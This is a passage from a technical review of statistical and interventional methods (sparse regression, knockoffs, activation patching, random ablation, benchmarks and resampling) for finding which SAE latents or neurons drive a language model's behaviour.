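Setting $X$ to any value would leave the score unchanged. More prompts would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise, and the lasso would select $X$ in almost every resample. If the regression also included $C$, the coefficients would be 1 for $C$ and 0 for $X$.

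Omitted token positions cause the same problem. Later layers can read from every token, so the derivation requires the latents and errors at all of them. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and a prompt of 50 tokens, that means 819,200 latent activations. Researchers usually reduce these to one number per latent, such as an average over the tokens, which weakens the regression's protection against proxies. Suppose $C$ is now a recorded latent's activation on the one token that matters, and the latent's average over the prompt equals $C$ plus noise with a variance of 0.25. An inert latent's average also equals $C$ plus separate noise with the same variance. The regression gives both a coefficient of 0.44, so the cause and the proxy look equally important.

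### Near-duplicates, interactions and shrinkage

If two latents always have the same activation, the recordings determine only the sum of their coefficients. One might have an effect of 1 and the other 0, or each might have an effect of 0.5. Grouping them helps because a researcher needs only the sum to predict the effect of ablating both together.

Regression can in principle separate nearly identical latents, but omitting a small influence on the score can reverse the result. Suppose two latents each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.99, and only the first affects the score, with a coefficient of 1. The second latent minus the first has a variance of 0.02. In the worst case, an omitted influence equal to this difference could make the regression give the first latent a coefficient of 0 and the second a coefficient of 1, even though the influence accounts for only 2% of the score's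 variance.

The score may also be nonlinear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this by removing random subsets of the 16 most active latents on each prompt and measuring the score each time. They then checked how well a sum of individual effects predicted the score for new subsets. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, individual effects left only about 2% of the variance unexplained on a typical prompt. Another test added combinations of 16 steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B. There, individual effects left 64% of the variation in performance on exam questions unexplained, and including the effects of pairs of directions reduced this to 39%.

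For some simple behaviours, adding up the latents' individual effects is a good approximation on a given prompt. A regression across prompts also assumes that each latent has the same effect on every prompt. If a latent raises the score by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its coefficient would be about zero, even though the effects on each prompt could be perfectly additive.

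A coefficient can equal a latent's average effect without matching its effect on any single prompt. Suppose the score is 1 when at least one of two latents is on and 0 otherwise, and that each is on for half the prompts, independently of the other. Each gets a coefficient of 0.5. Switching off an active latent lowers the score by 1 if the other is off and by 0 if the other is on, which averages to 0.5.

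The penalty also introduces bias, because it shrinks large coefficients and removes small ones. This especially affects latents that rarely fire. Suppose one latent fires on half the prompts and another on 1% of them, always with an activation of 1, and each raises the score by 1 when it fires. After the usual rescaling of predictors to equal variance, their coefficients are 0.5 and 0.1. If they are independent, a lasso with $\lambda = 0.2$ keeps the first at 0.3 and drops the second, though ablating either on a prompt where it fires would have the same effect. Refitting without the penalty corrects the first coefficient, but it still omits any cause the lasso dropped and can attribute that cause's effect to its proxies.

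### The model's output and the dataset's label

Everything above assumes that the regression predicts something the model does, such as the difference between two output logits. In many studies, it instead predicts a dataset label, such as whether a film review is positive. The derivation doesn't apply to labels, because intervening on the model can't change them. A regression that predicts a label finds latents that carry information about it, whether or not the model uses those latents.

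Models often carry information they don't use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model chose the wrong answer from a set of candidates. A linear classifier trained on the final layer's activations could identify the right answer in 74% of these trials, about 37 times the rate expected by chance. A regression trained to predict the correct answer would therefore select units that carry it even when the model answers something else. According to *Before the Choice* (2026), earlier work by Ravichander and others also found that classifiers can accurately read out properties that a model doesn't need for its task.

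*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the SAE latents with the most weight in a classifier with those to which the model's output was sensitive. The two groups overlapped only weakly. Ablating the latents that were in both groups flipped the output substantially more often than ablating the same number of random latents or of latents that only the classifier used.

Part of the explanation may be that latents differ in function. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguished latents that mainly respond to patterns in the input from latents that have a recognisable effect on the output, and found that few latents score highly on both. Steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding to its activations, worked two to three times better once they excluded latents with weak effects on the output. A regression that predicts a label will tend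 to favour latents that respond to the input, because the label describes the input.

A label can also be a poor guide to the concept it is supposed to represent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined the single most predictive latent for each of many datasets, and some of these latents had no apparent connection to the dataset's meaning. They may reflect an accidental pattern in how the examples were collected.

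Using the model's output as the response avoids these problems with labels, but not the problem of proxies. The inert latent with a slope of 0.8 predicted the model's output.

### Knockoffs applied to SAE latents

Knockoffs, the artificial copies that geneticists use to limit the share of false selections, have already had a trial on SAE latents. The analyst has to build the copies so that exchanging any latents with their copies leaves the joint distribution unchanged. After a lasso-type regression on the latents and their copies, each latent gets the statistic

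$$W_j = |\hat\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the latent's coefficient and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its copy's. The number of strongly negative values indicates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of latents with a statistic of $t$ or higher, and $N_-(t)$ the number with a statistic of $-t$ or lower. To keep the expected share of false selections below $q$, the analyst selects every latent with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

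$$1 + N_-(t) \le q\,N_+(t)$$

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar applied this method to Pythia-70M, a small open model, using an SAE with 32,768 latents. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and set $q$ at 0.1. The method selected 129 latents with a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a statistic of −0.158 or lower.

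Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents encode sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The method supports neither part of this claim. Under its definition, a selection is false if the latent adds no information about the label once the other 511 are known. A proxy for one of the 32,256 excluded latents does add information, so it would count as a correct selection. The analysis also used the dataset's label as the response variable and never used the model's output. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association with the task "does not necessarily imply causal importance" and reports no steering or ablation.

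A latent that fails to pass the threshold isn't necessarily noise, because near-duplicates make knockoffs much less sensitive. Enkhbayar used a common method of constructing the copies, which Liao, Shi and Xie (2026) also describe in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*. This method limits how much each copy can differ from its original, and the limit depends on the most redundant combination of predictors. If the latents are scaled to a variance of 1 and even one pair correlates at 0.99, every copy must correlate with its original at 0.98 or more. Every latent is then hard to distinguish from its copy in the regression, including latents unrelated to the duplicated pair.

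The 10% limit is also uncertain because it depends on knowing the joint distribution of the latents, which Enkhbayar modelled as Gaussian. One of the ten highest-ranked latents was active on only 5.2% of the sentences and zero on the rest. A copy drawn from a Gaussian distribution is almost never exactly zero, so swapping the two would be easy to detect. The true share of false selections could be higher or lower than 10%, and finding out would require a simulation with known answers.

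Two other figures in the paper add little evidence. The selected latents' average statistic was 5.4 times the average size of the others', but selecting latents for their high statistics guarantees a gap. Splitting normally distributed noise at its top quarter would give a ratio of about 2. The other figure is a classification accuracy of 77.4%, measured on the same sentences used to fit the classifier. The paper attributes this figure in one place to a classifier that used only the 129 selected latents, and in another to one that used all 512 and their copies. With the larger set, an unpenalised linear fit to pure noise would classify about 72% of its own training sentences correctly. The paper's penalty would lower that number, but the classifier would have to be tested on new sentences to find out how much of its accuracy comes from overfitting.

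### Sparse regressions tested by intervention

No published study appears to have combined a group penalty, refitting on resamples, ranking by selection frequency and testing by intervention on a language model. There also seems to be no clear example of anyone using the group lasso, the sparse group lasso or stability selection to choose latents or neurons for a behaviour. The closest work uses an ordinary lasso penalty on neurons to study hallucination, the tendency of models to give false answers with confidence.

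Gao, Chen and colleagues (*H-Neurons*, 2025) had six models answer trivia questions repeatedly and labelled each answer correct or hallucinated. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output on the answer's tokens, then fitted a logistic regression (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes) with a lasso penalty, which kept fewer than one neuron in a thousand. Classifiers using these neurons identified hallucinations on trivia questions with 70 to 84% accuracy, compared with 56 to 68% for the same number of random neurons.

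Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the neurons that predicted hallucination by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user's objections and obey harmful instructions. This is evidence that the selected neurons can influence behaviour. But they had used regression to select neurons that predicted false answers to trivia questions, and in the interventions they measured excessive compliance, which they believe underlies hallucination.

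Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, measured hallucination itself. They repeated the selection in five models and six domains, including law, finance and computer code, and intervened in three of the models. Setting the selected neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. Tripling their activations had an equally small effect. The neurons predicted hallucination well within their own domain, so this is a fairly direct example of units that predict a behaviour without controlling it, at least when changed as a small set.

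Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) come nearest to testing the whole question in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, because they examined correlation, resampling and intervention together. They fitted the regression to 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B and refitted it on five bootstrap samples. They measured the overlap between two refits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons selected in both divided by the number selected in at least one. They also ranked the neurons with a squared penalty, which spreads weight over correlated predictors.

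| Questions | Neurons selected | Number correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Average overlap between refits | Share also ranked high with a squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches (NQ-Open) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

An overlap of 0.47 means that two sets of ten neurons share about six. Vote splitting would produce this kind of instability, since 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a close substitute. But the biomedical neurons all had substitutes too and were the most stable, so correlation alone doesn't explain the differences between datasets. Five refits are also too few for a useful ranking, because a neuron's selection frequency could only be a multiple of 0.2.

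The interventions had small effects. Suppressing nine neurons selected on trivia questions reduced Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, and suppressing random neurons from the same layers reduced it to 48.2%. In a medical version of the model, suppression reduced accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%, while accuracy under the random control was 50.4%. Cavus and colleagues interpret this as a causal effect beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares suppression with the unmodified model, not with the random control. Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy in both models. If the neurons controlled hallucination in one direction, suppression and amplification should have had opposite effects, so a plausible alternative explanation is that both interventions disrupted the model more generally.

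Other studies use resampling or a lasso penalty for different purposes. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) ranks neurons by how specifically they respond to a language, then filters the list by repeating the ranking on bootstrap samples and replacing neurons whose association changes sign too often. It uses no regression or groups. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) uses lasso regression to predict latents from one another. It then sets latents to zero in the fitted equations and calculates the effect on the other latents. The method scores well on this test, but it never changes GPT-2's activations, so the result applies only to the fitted equations.

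Selecting latents from recorded activations can work when the comparison rules out the likely proxies. To find latents specific to a language, *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) kept those that fired on all 100 sentences in that language. It then discarded any that also fired on every sequence of random tokens, since these probably responded to punctuation or other general properties of text. Fewer than five latents per language typically remained. Removing the directions of the top two in a layer made Llama 3.1 8B substantially worse at predicting text in that language and had almost no effect on other languages. English was an exception, since removing its directions had almost no effect on predicting English in most layers. The method needed neither a lasso nor resampling, but a language is an unusually easy target because it affects nearly every token.

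A weak effect can also mean that other units carry the same signal. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) selected GPT-2 latents that responded to particular names and ablated them in a task where the model has to name the right person. Ablating one latent reduced the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where the latent's name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Yet the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with fifteen of these latents ablated at once. *Many Are My Names* (2026) warns that ablating a single latent often misses its role because near-duplicates or latents on other tokens can supply the same information. This could also explain the null result for hallucination neurons, since most of the neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected had close substitutes that the interventions left active.

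## Selecting units by intervening on them

The studies of hallucination neurons selected units by regression and intervened on them only afterwards. A researcher can instead intervene first and select units by how much changing each one shifts the score.

### Changing one unit at a time

Activation patching uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. A model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is", so the behaviour score can be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. They then rerun the first prompt, overwrite one unit's activation $a$ with $a'$, its value on the second prompt, let the later layers recompute, and measure the change in the score $M$:

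$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

This takes one run per unit, or 100,000 runs for 100,000 latents on a single prompt. If the replacement value is zero, most of these runs are unnecessary, because switching off an inactive latent changes nothing. An SAE that keeps 64 latents per token can have at most 3,200 active on a 50-token prompt, so testing each one is feasible. Testing every pair of these would take about five million runs. The argument that direct experiments take too much compute therefore applies mainly to combinations of latents and to large sets of prompts.

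Attribution patching estimates the effects of all units from one backward pass, the computation that gives the gradient of the score:

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

This estimate is exact if the score is linear in the activation, as in the previous section's derivation, but it can be badly wrong if the score has levelled off. Suppose a unit with an activation of 3 contributes $1 - e^{-a}$ to the score. Setting the activation to zero lowers the score by 0.95, but the gradient at 3 is 0.05, so the predicted fall is $3 \times 0.05 = 0.15$. Integrated gradients, a common correction, averages the gradient at several points between the original and new activations. With ten points, it predicts a fall of about 0.81.

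Errors of this kind are common in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the approximation explained only 27% of the variance in exact patching effects. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), most of the error is quadratic in the size of the change, so a second-order term can remove much of it. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, which suggests using exact patching for the worst cases and the gradient for the rest. *AtP* (2024) describes a failure that is more serious for selection, in which an important unit scores near zero because its positive and negative effects nearly cancel in the gradient. Its remedy includes patching random subsets of the low-scoring units to check for missed causes.

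### Regression on random ablations

Random subsets can also be the basis of the whole method. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced a procedure called COAR, for component attribution via regression. It switches off a random 5 or 10% of a model's components, records the score on a fixed input, and repeats this many thousands of times with new random subsets. An ordinary linear regression then predicts the score from which components were on:

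$$M \approx b + \sum_j w_j s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if component $j$ was on and 0 if it was off, and $w_j$ estimates how much component $j$ adds to the score, averaged over the random states of the other components.

Shah and colleagues worked mostly with image classifiers, in which a component was a filter or a row of weights. For a network with 22,720 components, they fitted COAR to 100,000 random ablations and then tested it on new random subsets. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for predictions that added up the effects of ablating each component alone. The comparison somewhat favours COAR, which was tested on the same kind of ablation it was fitted to, but it also shows that effects measured one at a time can be a poor guide to joint effects. COAR also gave useful predictions for two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

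In another experiment they planted the behaviour by training a classifier on data in which half the aeroplane pictures contained a small blue square. Adding the square to other pictures then cut the classifier's accuracy from 89% to 37%. They used ten pairs of pictures, with and without the square, to select 25 components, about 1% of the total. Ablating these components raised accuracy on pictures with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most one percentage point.

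The design removes the correlation problem from the earlier sections. A random draw decides separately whether each latent stays on, so the on/off indicators of two latents are uncorrelated even if their activations are identical. (COAR ablates a fixed number of components per run, which creates a correlation of about −0.00004 with 22,720 components.) The effects of two such latents can therefore be estimated separately, which is impossible from recordings. Switching off an inert proxy does nothing, so its coefficient is zero apart from noise, however well its activation predicts the score. Unrecorded causes can't bias the result because they don't influence the draw.

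Some correlation between indicators remains by chance, but it shrinks with more runs. With 1,000 units and 20,000 runs, the largest correlation would be about 0.035. Zhao and Yu's condition is guaranteed to hold for ten causes when all correlations are below 0.05. Correlations between activations on natural text would often exceed that limit.

### Adding groups and resampling

*ProxySPEX* (2025) fits a lasso to this kind of data. It ablates 5,000 random subsets of 96 attention heads and uses the lasso as one way to estimate how the heads contribute to accuracy on history questions. No published study seems to add a group penalty, but the genetic procedure is easy to adapt. Each observation is one run of the model, each predictor is a latent's indicator, and the response is the change in score relative to the same prompt without ablation. Subtracting the unablated score matters when the runs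 cover many prompts, because differences between prompts would otherwise add noise.

The researcher can then fit a group lasso, refit it on random halves of the runs, and rank the groups by how often they are selected. All the runs from a given prompt should go into the same half to keep the halves independent, unless the study concerns only that prompt.

When the indicators are uncorrelated, a group's entry score no longer depends on which other groups are in the model. Joint and separate fitting therefore select the same groups, as long as the groups don't overlap. In the capital-city example, where latents 1 and 4 were the causes, the pair selected from recorded activations depended on the grouping. With random ablations and effects measured on the same scale, the pair containing latent 1 has an entry score of 0.5 and the other pair has 0.4 under either grouping.

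The bound on false selections also becomes more useful. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's proof requires irrelevant predictors to be interchangeable, which is implausible for activations. Here every indicator is drawn at random in the same way, and the score doesn't depend on the indicators of inert latents, so those latents are interchangeable. In the earlier example with 16,384 latents, the bound is still 0.19, but a false selection now means selecting a latent whose ablation has no effect. The bound still assumes that the procedure does no worse than random guessing, and it counts a latent with a negligible effect as a correct selection. Since nearly every active latent has some small effect, the researcher would also need to look at the size of the coefficients.

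A group penalty is less necessary in this design than in genetics, because the predictors are not correlated and an ordinary regression with enough runs would estimate every effect. The penalty can still combine many weak effects in one group and work with fewer runs than there are latents, but both advantages depend on grouping the causes together.

### When either of two units is enough

In one of the toy circuits from the first section, the score is 1 if either of two units is on and 0 if both are off. Activation patching gives each unit an effect of zero because the other is enough for the behaviour.

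Now let each unit stay on with probability $p$, independently of the other. When the first unit is on, the score is always 1. When it is off, the score is 1 only if the second is on, which happens with probability $p$. The first unit's main effect is therefore

$$1 - p$$

and by symmetry so is the second's. Random ablation can find both units, but not easily when it ablates few units per run. The table gives the number of runs that would put the estimate five standard errors from zero if the other variation in the score had a standard deviation of 1.

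| Probability of staying on | Effect of each redundant unit | Runs for a redundant unit | Runs for a unit that is needed on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 211,000 | 530 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 28,000 | 280 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 2,100 | 130 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 400 | 100 |

With three interchangeable units the effect falls to $(1-p)^2$, or 0.0025 at the top rate.

Most behaviours would not survive ablating half the units in every run. If ten other units must all be on, the effect of each redundant unit becomes $(1-p)p^{10}$. That is 0.030 at $p = 0.95$ and 0.0005 at $p = 0.5$, and it peaks at 0.035 when about 9% of units are off. The 5 to 10% that Shah and colleagues used is close to this peak, but the best rate depends on how many units are necessary, which nobody knows in advance. A researcher could therefore run the design at two or three rates. A coefficient that grows as the ablation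 rate rises is a sign of redundancy.

Ablating whole groups solves the problem more directly. If both units are in one group and a single draw switches the group on or off, the group's effect is 1 whatever the value of $p$. A group penalty on separate indicators doesn't achieve this, because it only combines the two small main effects, whose norm at $p = 0.95$ is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.05 \approx 0.07$. But ablating whole groups will miss a group in which one latent raises the score by 1 and another lowers it by 1. Separate indicators would give that group a norm of 1.41. Because each design can miss groups that the other finds, a careful study would use both.

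Using one indicator per group also means that a few hundred groups need only a few thousand runs and no penalty. Inert groups are interchangeable whatever their sizes, so the error bound needs no calibrated weights. Overlapping groups cause no ties, because their indicators stay uncorrelated even though a shared latent is switched off whenever either group is. The co-activation modules described earlier would be natural groups to test. However, if redundant latents are in different groups, the problem recurs between groups.

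### Redundancy in real models

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small and the task of indirect object identification (IOI). After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should name Mary. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally prefers the right name by 2.57 logits, and that ablating all three heads reduces this preference by only 0.28. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which first described these heads, reports a drop of 5%, perhaps because it used a different replacement value. Eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Ablating them together with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

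Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed for one unit at a time in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen primary set removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the ranking depends on removing the right heads first. The same approach would work for groups of latents. After a first round of selection, a researcher could ablate everything selected and run a second round on the rest.

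Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent backups are counterweights, which push against a signal while it is present and stop when it disappears. In each of four models, they varied the strength of one or two neurons that carried a true-or-false judgement, and measured how much other units contributed to the answer. The contribution of 68 of 81 units changed roughly in a straight line with the signal, whereas a unit that switched on only after a failure would have shown a bend. Of these 68 units, 52 were counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives some support, reporting that as ten retrieval heads were removed one by one from Pythia-410M, other heads that normally suppress copied words gradually stopped doing so.

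How often single ablations miss a cause depends on how much the counterweights cancel. If a counterweight cancels 30% of a unit's contribution of 1, ablating the unit still lowers the score by 0.7. Single ablations would then understate most effects without hiding them. A counterweight would have to cancel nearly all of a unit's contribution to resemble the case with two interchangeable units, and the name movers come close to that. Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 units because their output weights involved words for true and false, so the proportion of counterweights among other units could be quite different.

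### Activations outside their usual range

The main objection to ablation is that it can put a model into a state that never occurs on real text, so the score may change even if later layers don't normally use the unit.

Realistic replacement values don't fully prevent this, because the combination can still be unrealistic. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple geometry. Suppose two units' activations always lie within a circle of radius 1, and one prompt gives (0.9, 0.1) while another gives (0.1, 0.9). Patching the second unit's value from the second prompt into the first gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle. Ablating hundreds of latents at random must produce many such combinations.

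The replacement value also determines how much of a signal the intervention removes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Setting it to 2 removes the distinction. Setting it to 0 on a true statement overshoots the value for false statements, and on a false statement it strengthens the "false" signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore treat zero, mean and resampled values as uncontrolled doses of one intervention.

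Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the unit carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or confuse later layers. To reduce spoofing, they replace the unit with the constant that does the least damage on average:

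$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x), M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $x$, $M_a(x)$ is the output with the unit fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower expected $\mathcal{L}$ than the best constant. If the replacement is random, its expected $\mathcal{L}$ is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it.

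For the median component on the IOI task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage that the older methods attribute to a component comes from the replacement. The choice of replacement also changes how components rank. Patching from a matched prompt with different names is often considered the most realistic intervention, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from optimal ablation but only 0.59 with the one from zero ablation.

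A selection based on zero ablation could therefore include many units only because zeroing them disrupts the model. Optimal ablation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since every possible constant may pass false information to later layers. Optimal ablation is also harder to use with random subsets, because the best constant for a unit ablated alone may not be the best when a thousand others are ablated too. The researcher would therefore have to fit the constants under random ablation.

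Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often interventions succeed for the wrong reason. They added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could produce the expected answer when an intervention pushed activations out of their usual range. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance from normal activations at the point of intervention was worse than chance at detecting wrong-mechanism successes, which were closer to normal than genuine ones. A better test was to rerun the model with the later neurons confined to their usual ranges and check whether it still gave the expected answer.

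In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended strongly on neurons outside their usual ranges. This is reassuring for ordinary patching, but the test missed almost all the planted pathways in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen also changed one activation vector at a time, so their result doesn't cover ablating hundreds of units at random. Directions trained to change the answer were the most prone to the problem. On the "he" or "she" task, 81 to 100% of their successes relied mostly on hidden pathways whenever these pushed individual neurons out of range. Latents and neurons aren't optimised for their effect on the score, which favours selecting from a fixed list of units.

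### Single latents and small sets of neurons

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated latents that have an unusually clear meaning because each is tied to a single word. They set each latent to zero wherever it was active and measured the change in its word's logit. As controls, they ablated other latents from the same SAE with similar activations. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, ablating the single-word latents lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls.

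The test compares whole layers, so it doesn't show that each latent is necessary. Most of the individual effects were tiny. Among latents for content nouns, the largest category, the average change was −0.06 logits, and only 13% changed the logit by more than 0.1. Among latents for numbers, the average was −0.52, and 58% changed the logit by more than 0.1. The measure may also miss what early latents do. An early latent for "river" fires where the word appears, and the model seldom predicts "river" again as the next word. This could partly explain why, in some of the SAEs, ablations in late layers had at least 13 times the effect of those in early layers.

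Redundancy also differed between SAEs. With one family, LlamaScope, the word returned to near its original rank after 96 to 98% of ablations, compared with 62 to 71% for the SAEs of two Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the SAEs were trained. However, they did not test LlamaScope on the same language models as the other SAE families, so the language models could be responsible.

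Neurons don't depend on SAE training, and they may be a better basis for selection than researchers once thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences using a form of attribution patching that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. They kept the top neurons, set the rest to their average activations, and measured how much of the model's score remained on 40 new pairs. Keeping about 200 neurons, with a neuron counted separately at each token, preserved nearly all of the score, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. Selecting SAE latents instead required about as many units.

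Earlier work found neurons less useful because of two choices. It usually measured a layer's neurons after the model had mixed their outputs together, which required about 100 times as many units. It also used integrated gradients, which gave a less accurate ranking here and took ten backward passes instead of one.

Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they sorted 23 influential neurons into six clusters by their descriptions, and changing the activations of five of the clusters altered the model's top answer in the expected way. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. These results support the assumption behind any sparse selection method, that a small set of units can account for a behaviour. However, the tasks were simple and templated,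 and the researchers found the neurons without a lasso, groups or resampling.

### Tests with known or agreed answers

A method can select units that preserve the score and still misidentify the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit can appear to recover the full behaviour if it contains half of the components that help and none of those that hurt. Testing methods on models whose circuits are known is therefore useful.

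Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They trained a small model to perform the IOI task through a circuit they had specified, then scored how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. The true circuit is unknown in ordinary models, so there they measured how much the selected circuits' behaviour differed from the full model's over a range of circuit sizes, with 0 as the best score.

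| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, IOI (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask, many connections at a time | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
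| Similarity of activations, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching did worse than random scores on the known circuit, although it measures each connection's effect directly. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for its uneven results. It was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of ablating one connection may not predict the effect of ablating many. If the second reason is right, methods that ablate many units together should do better, but the learned mask does this and was not the best method either. The known circuit also comes from just one small model, and random scores averaged 0.44 on it, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

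Of the methods in the table, the one based on similar activations is closest to selecting units from recordings. It nearly matched attribution patching on the known circuit, but it was far behind on ordinary models, and on Qwen it was barely better than random.

A second part of the benchmark tests units against concepts that researchers agree a task should involve, such as the country a city is in. For each concept, a method selects part of an activation vector and swaps it with the corresponding part from another prompt. The swap should change only the answers that depend on the concept. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes in Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers. The last two columns use the same selection method, which uses the effects of swaps to learn which units to include.

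| Concept | Directions trained for the concept | Entries of the activation vector | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer (science questions) | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Right answer itself (science questions) | 88 | 82 | 70 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 64 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 53 | 49 |
| Language of a city | 62 | 54 | 53 |

SAE latents did no better than the raw entries of the vector on any of these concepts. Mueller and colleagues call these entries neurons, but they are different from the neurons that Arora and colleagues studied, which are inside a layer. The trained directions did best, as expected, since they are the only option built for the concept. If a concept is spread over many latents, even a perfect selection procedure would return an awkward set of units.

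The benchmark doesn't include regression on random ablations, with or without groups, so it doesn't measure how accurately that method finds a known circuit. A competition that used the same benchmark gives some reason to add resampling to methods based on intervention. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), two of the most effective strategies for finding circuits were combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

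## What resampling shows about circuits found in models

Resampling can also test a method that selects units by intervention. A researcher reruns the method on different prompts and checks which units it selects again. Most studies of this kind look for circuits made of edges, which are connections that carry the output of one component, such as an attention head or a layer's block of neurons, to a later component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the usual count.

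### How much circuits change with the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) drew 100 bootstrap samples of prompts for each task and searched for a circuit on each sample. They used EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients that scores every edge on every prompt, averages the scores across prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. The Jaccard index between pairs of circuits, which is the share of their combined edges that appear in both, averaged 0.561 over all models and tasks. Two circuits of 100 edges with that index have about 72 edges in common. That is far more than chance would produce, but over a quarter of each circuit is still missing from the other.

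They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrased ones, and measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. The table shows some of the results, with circuit error in brackets.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap samples | Newly generated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | GPT-2 small | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) |
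| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.06) |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.77) |
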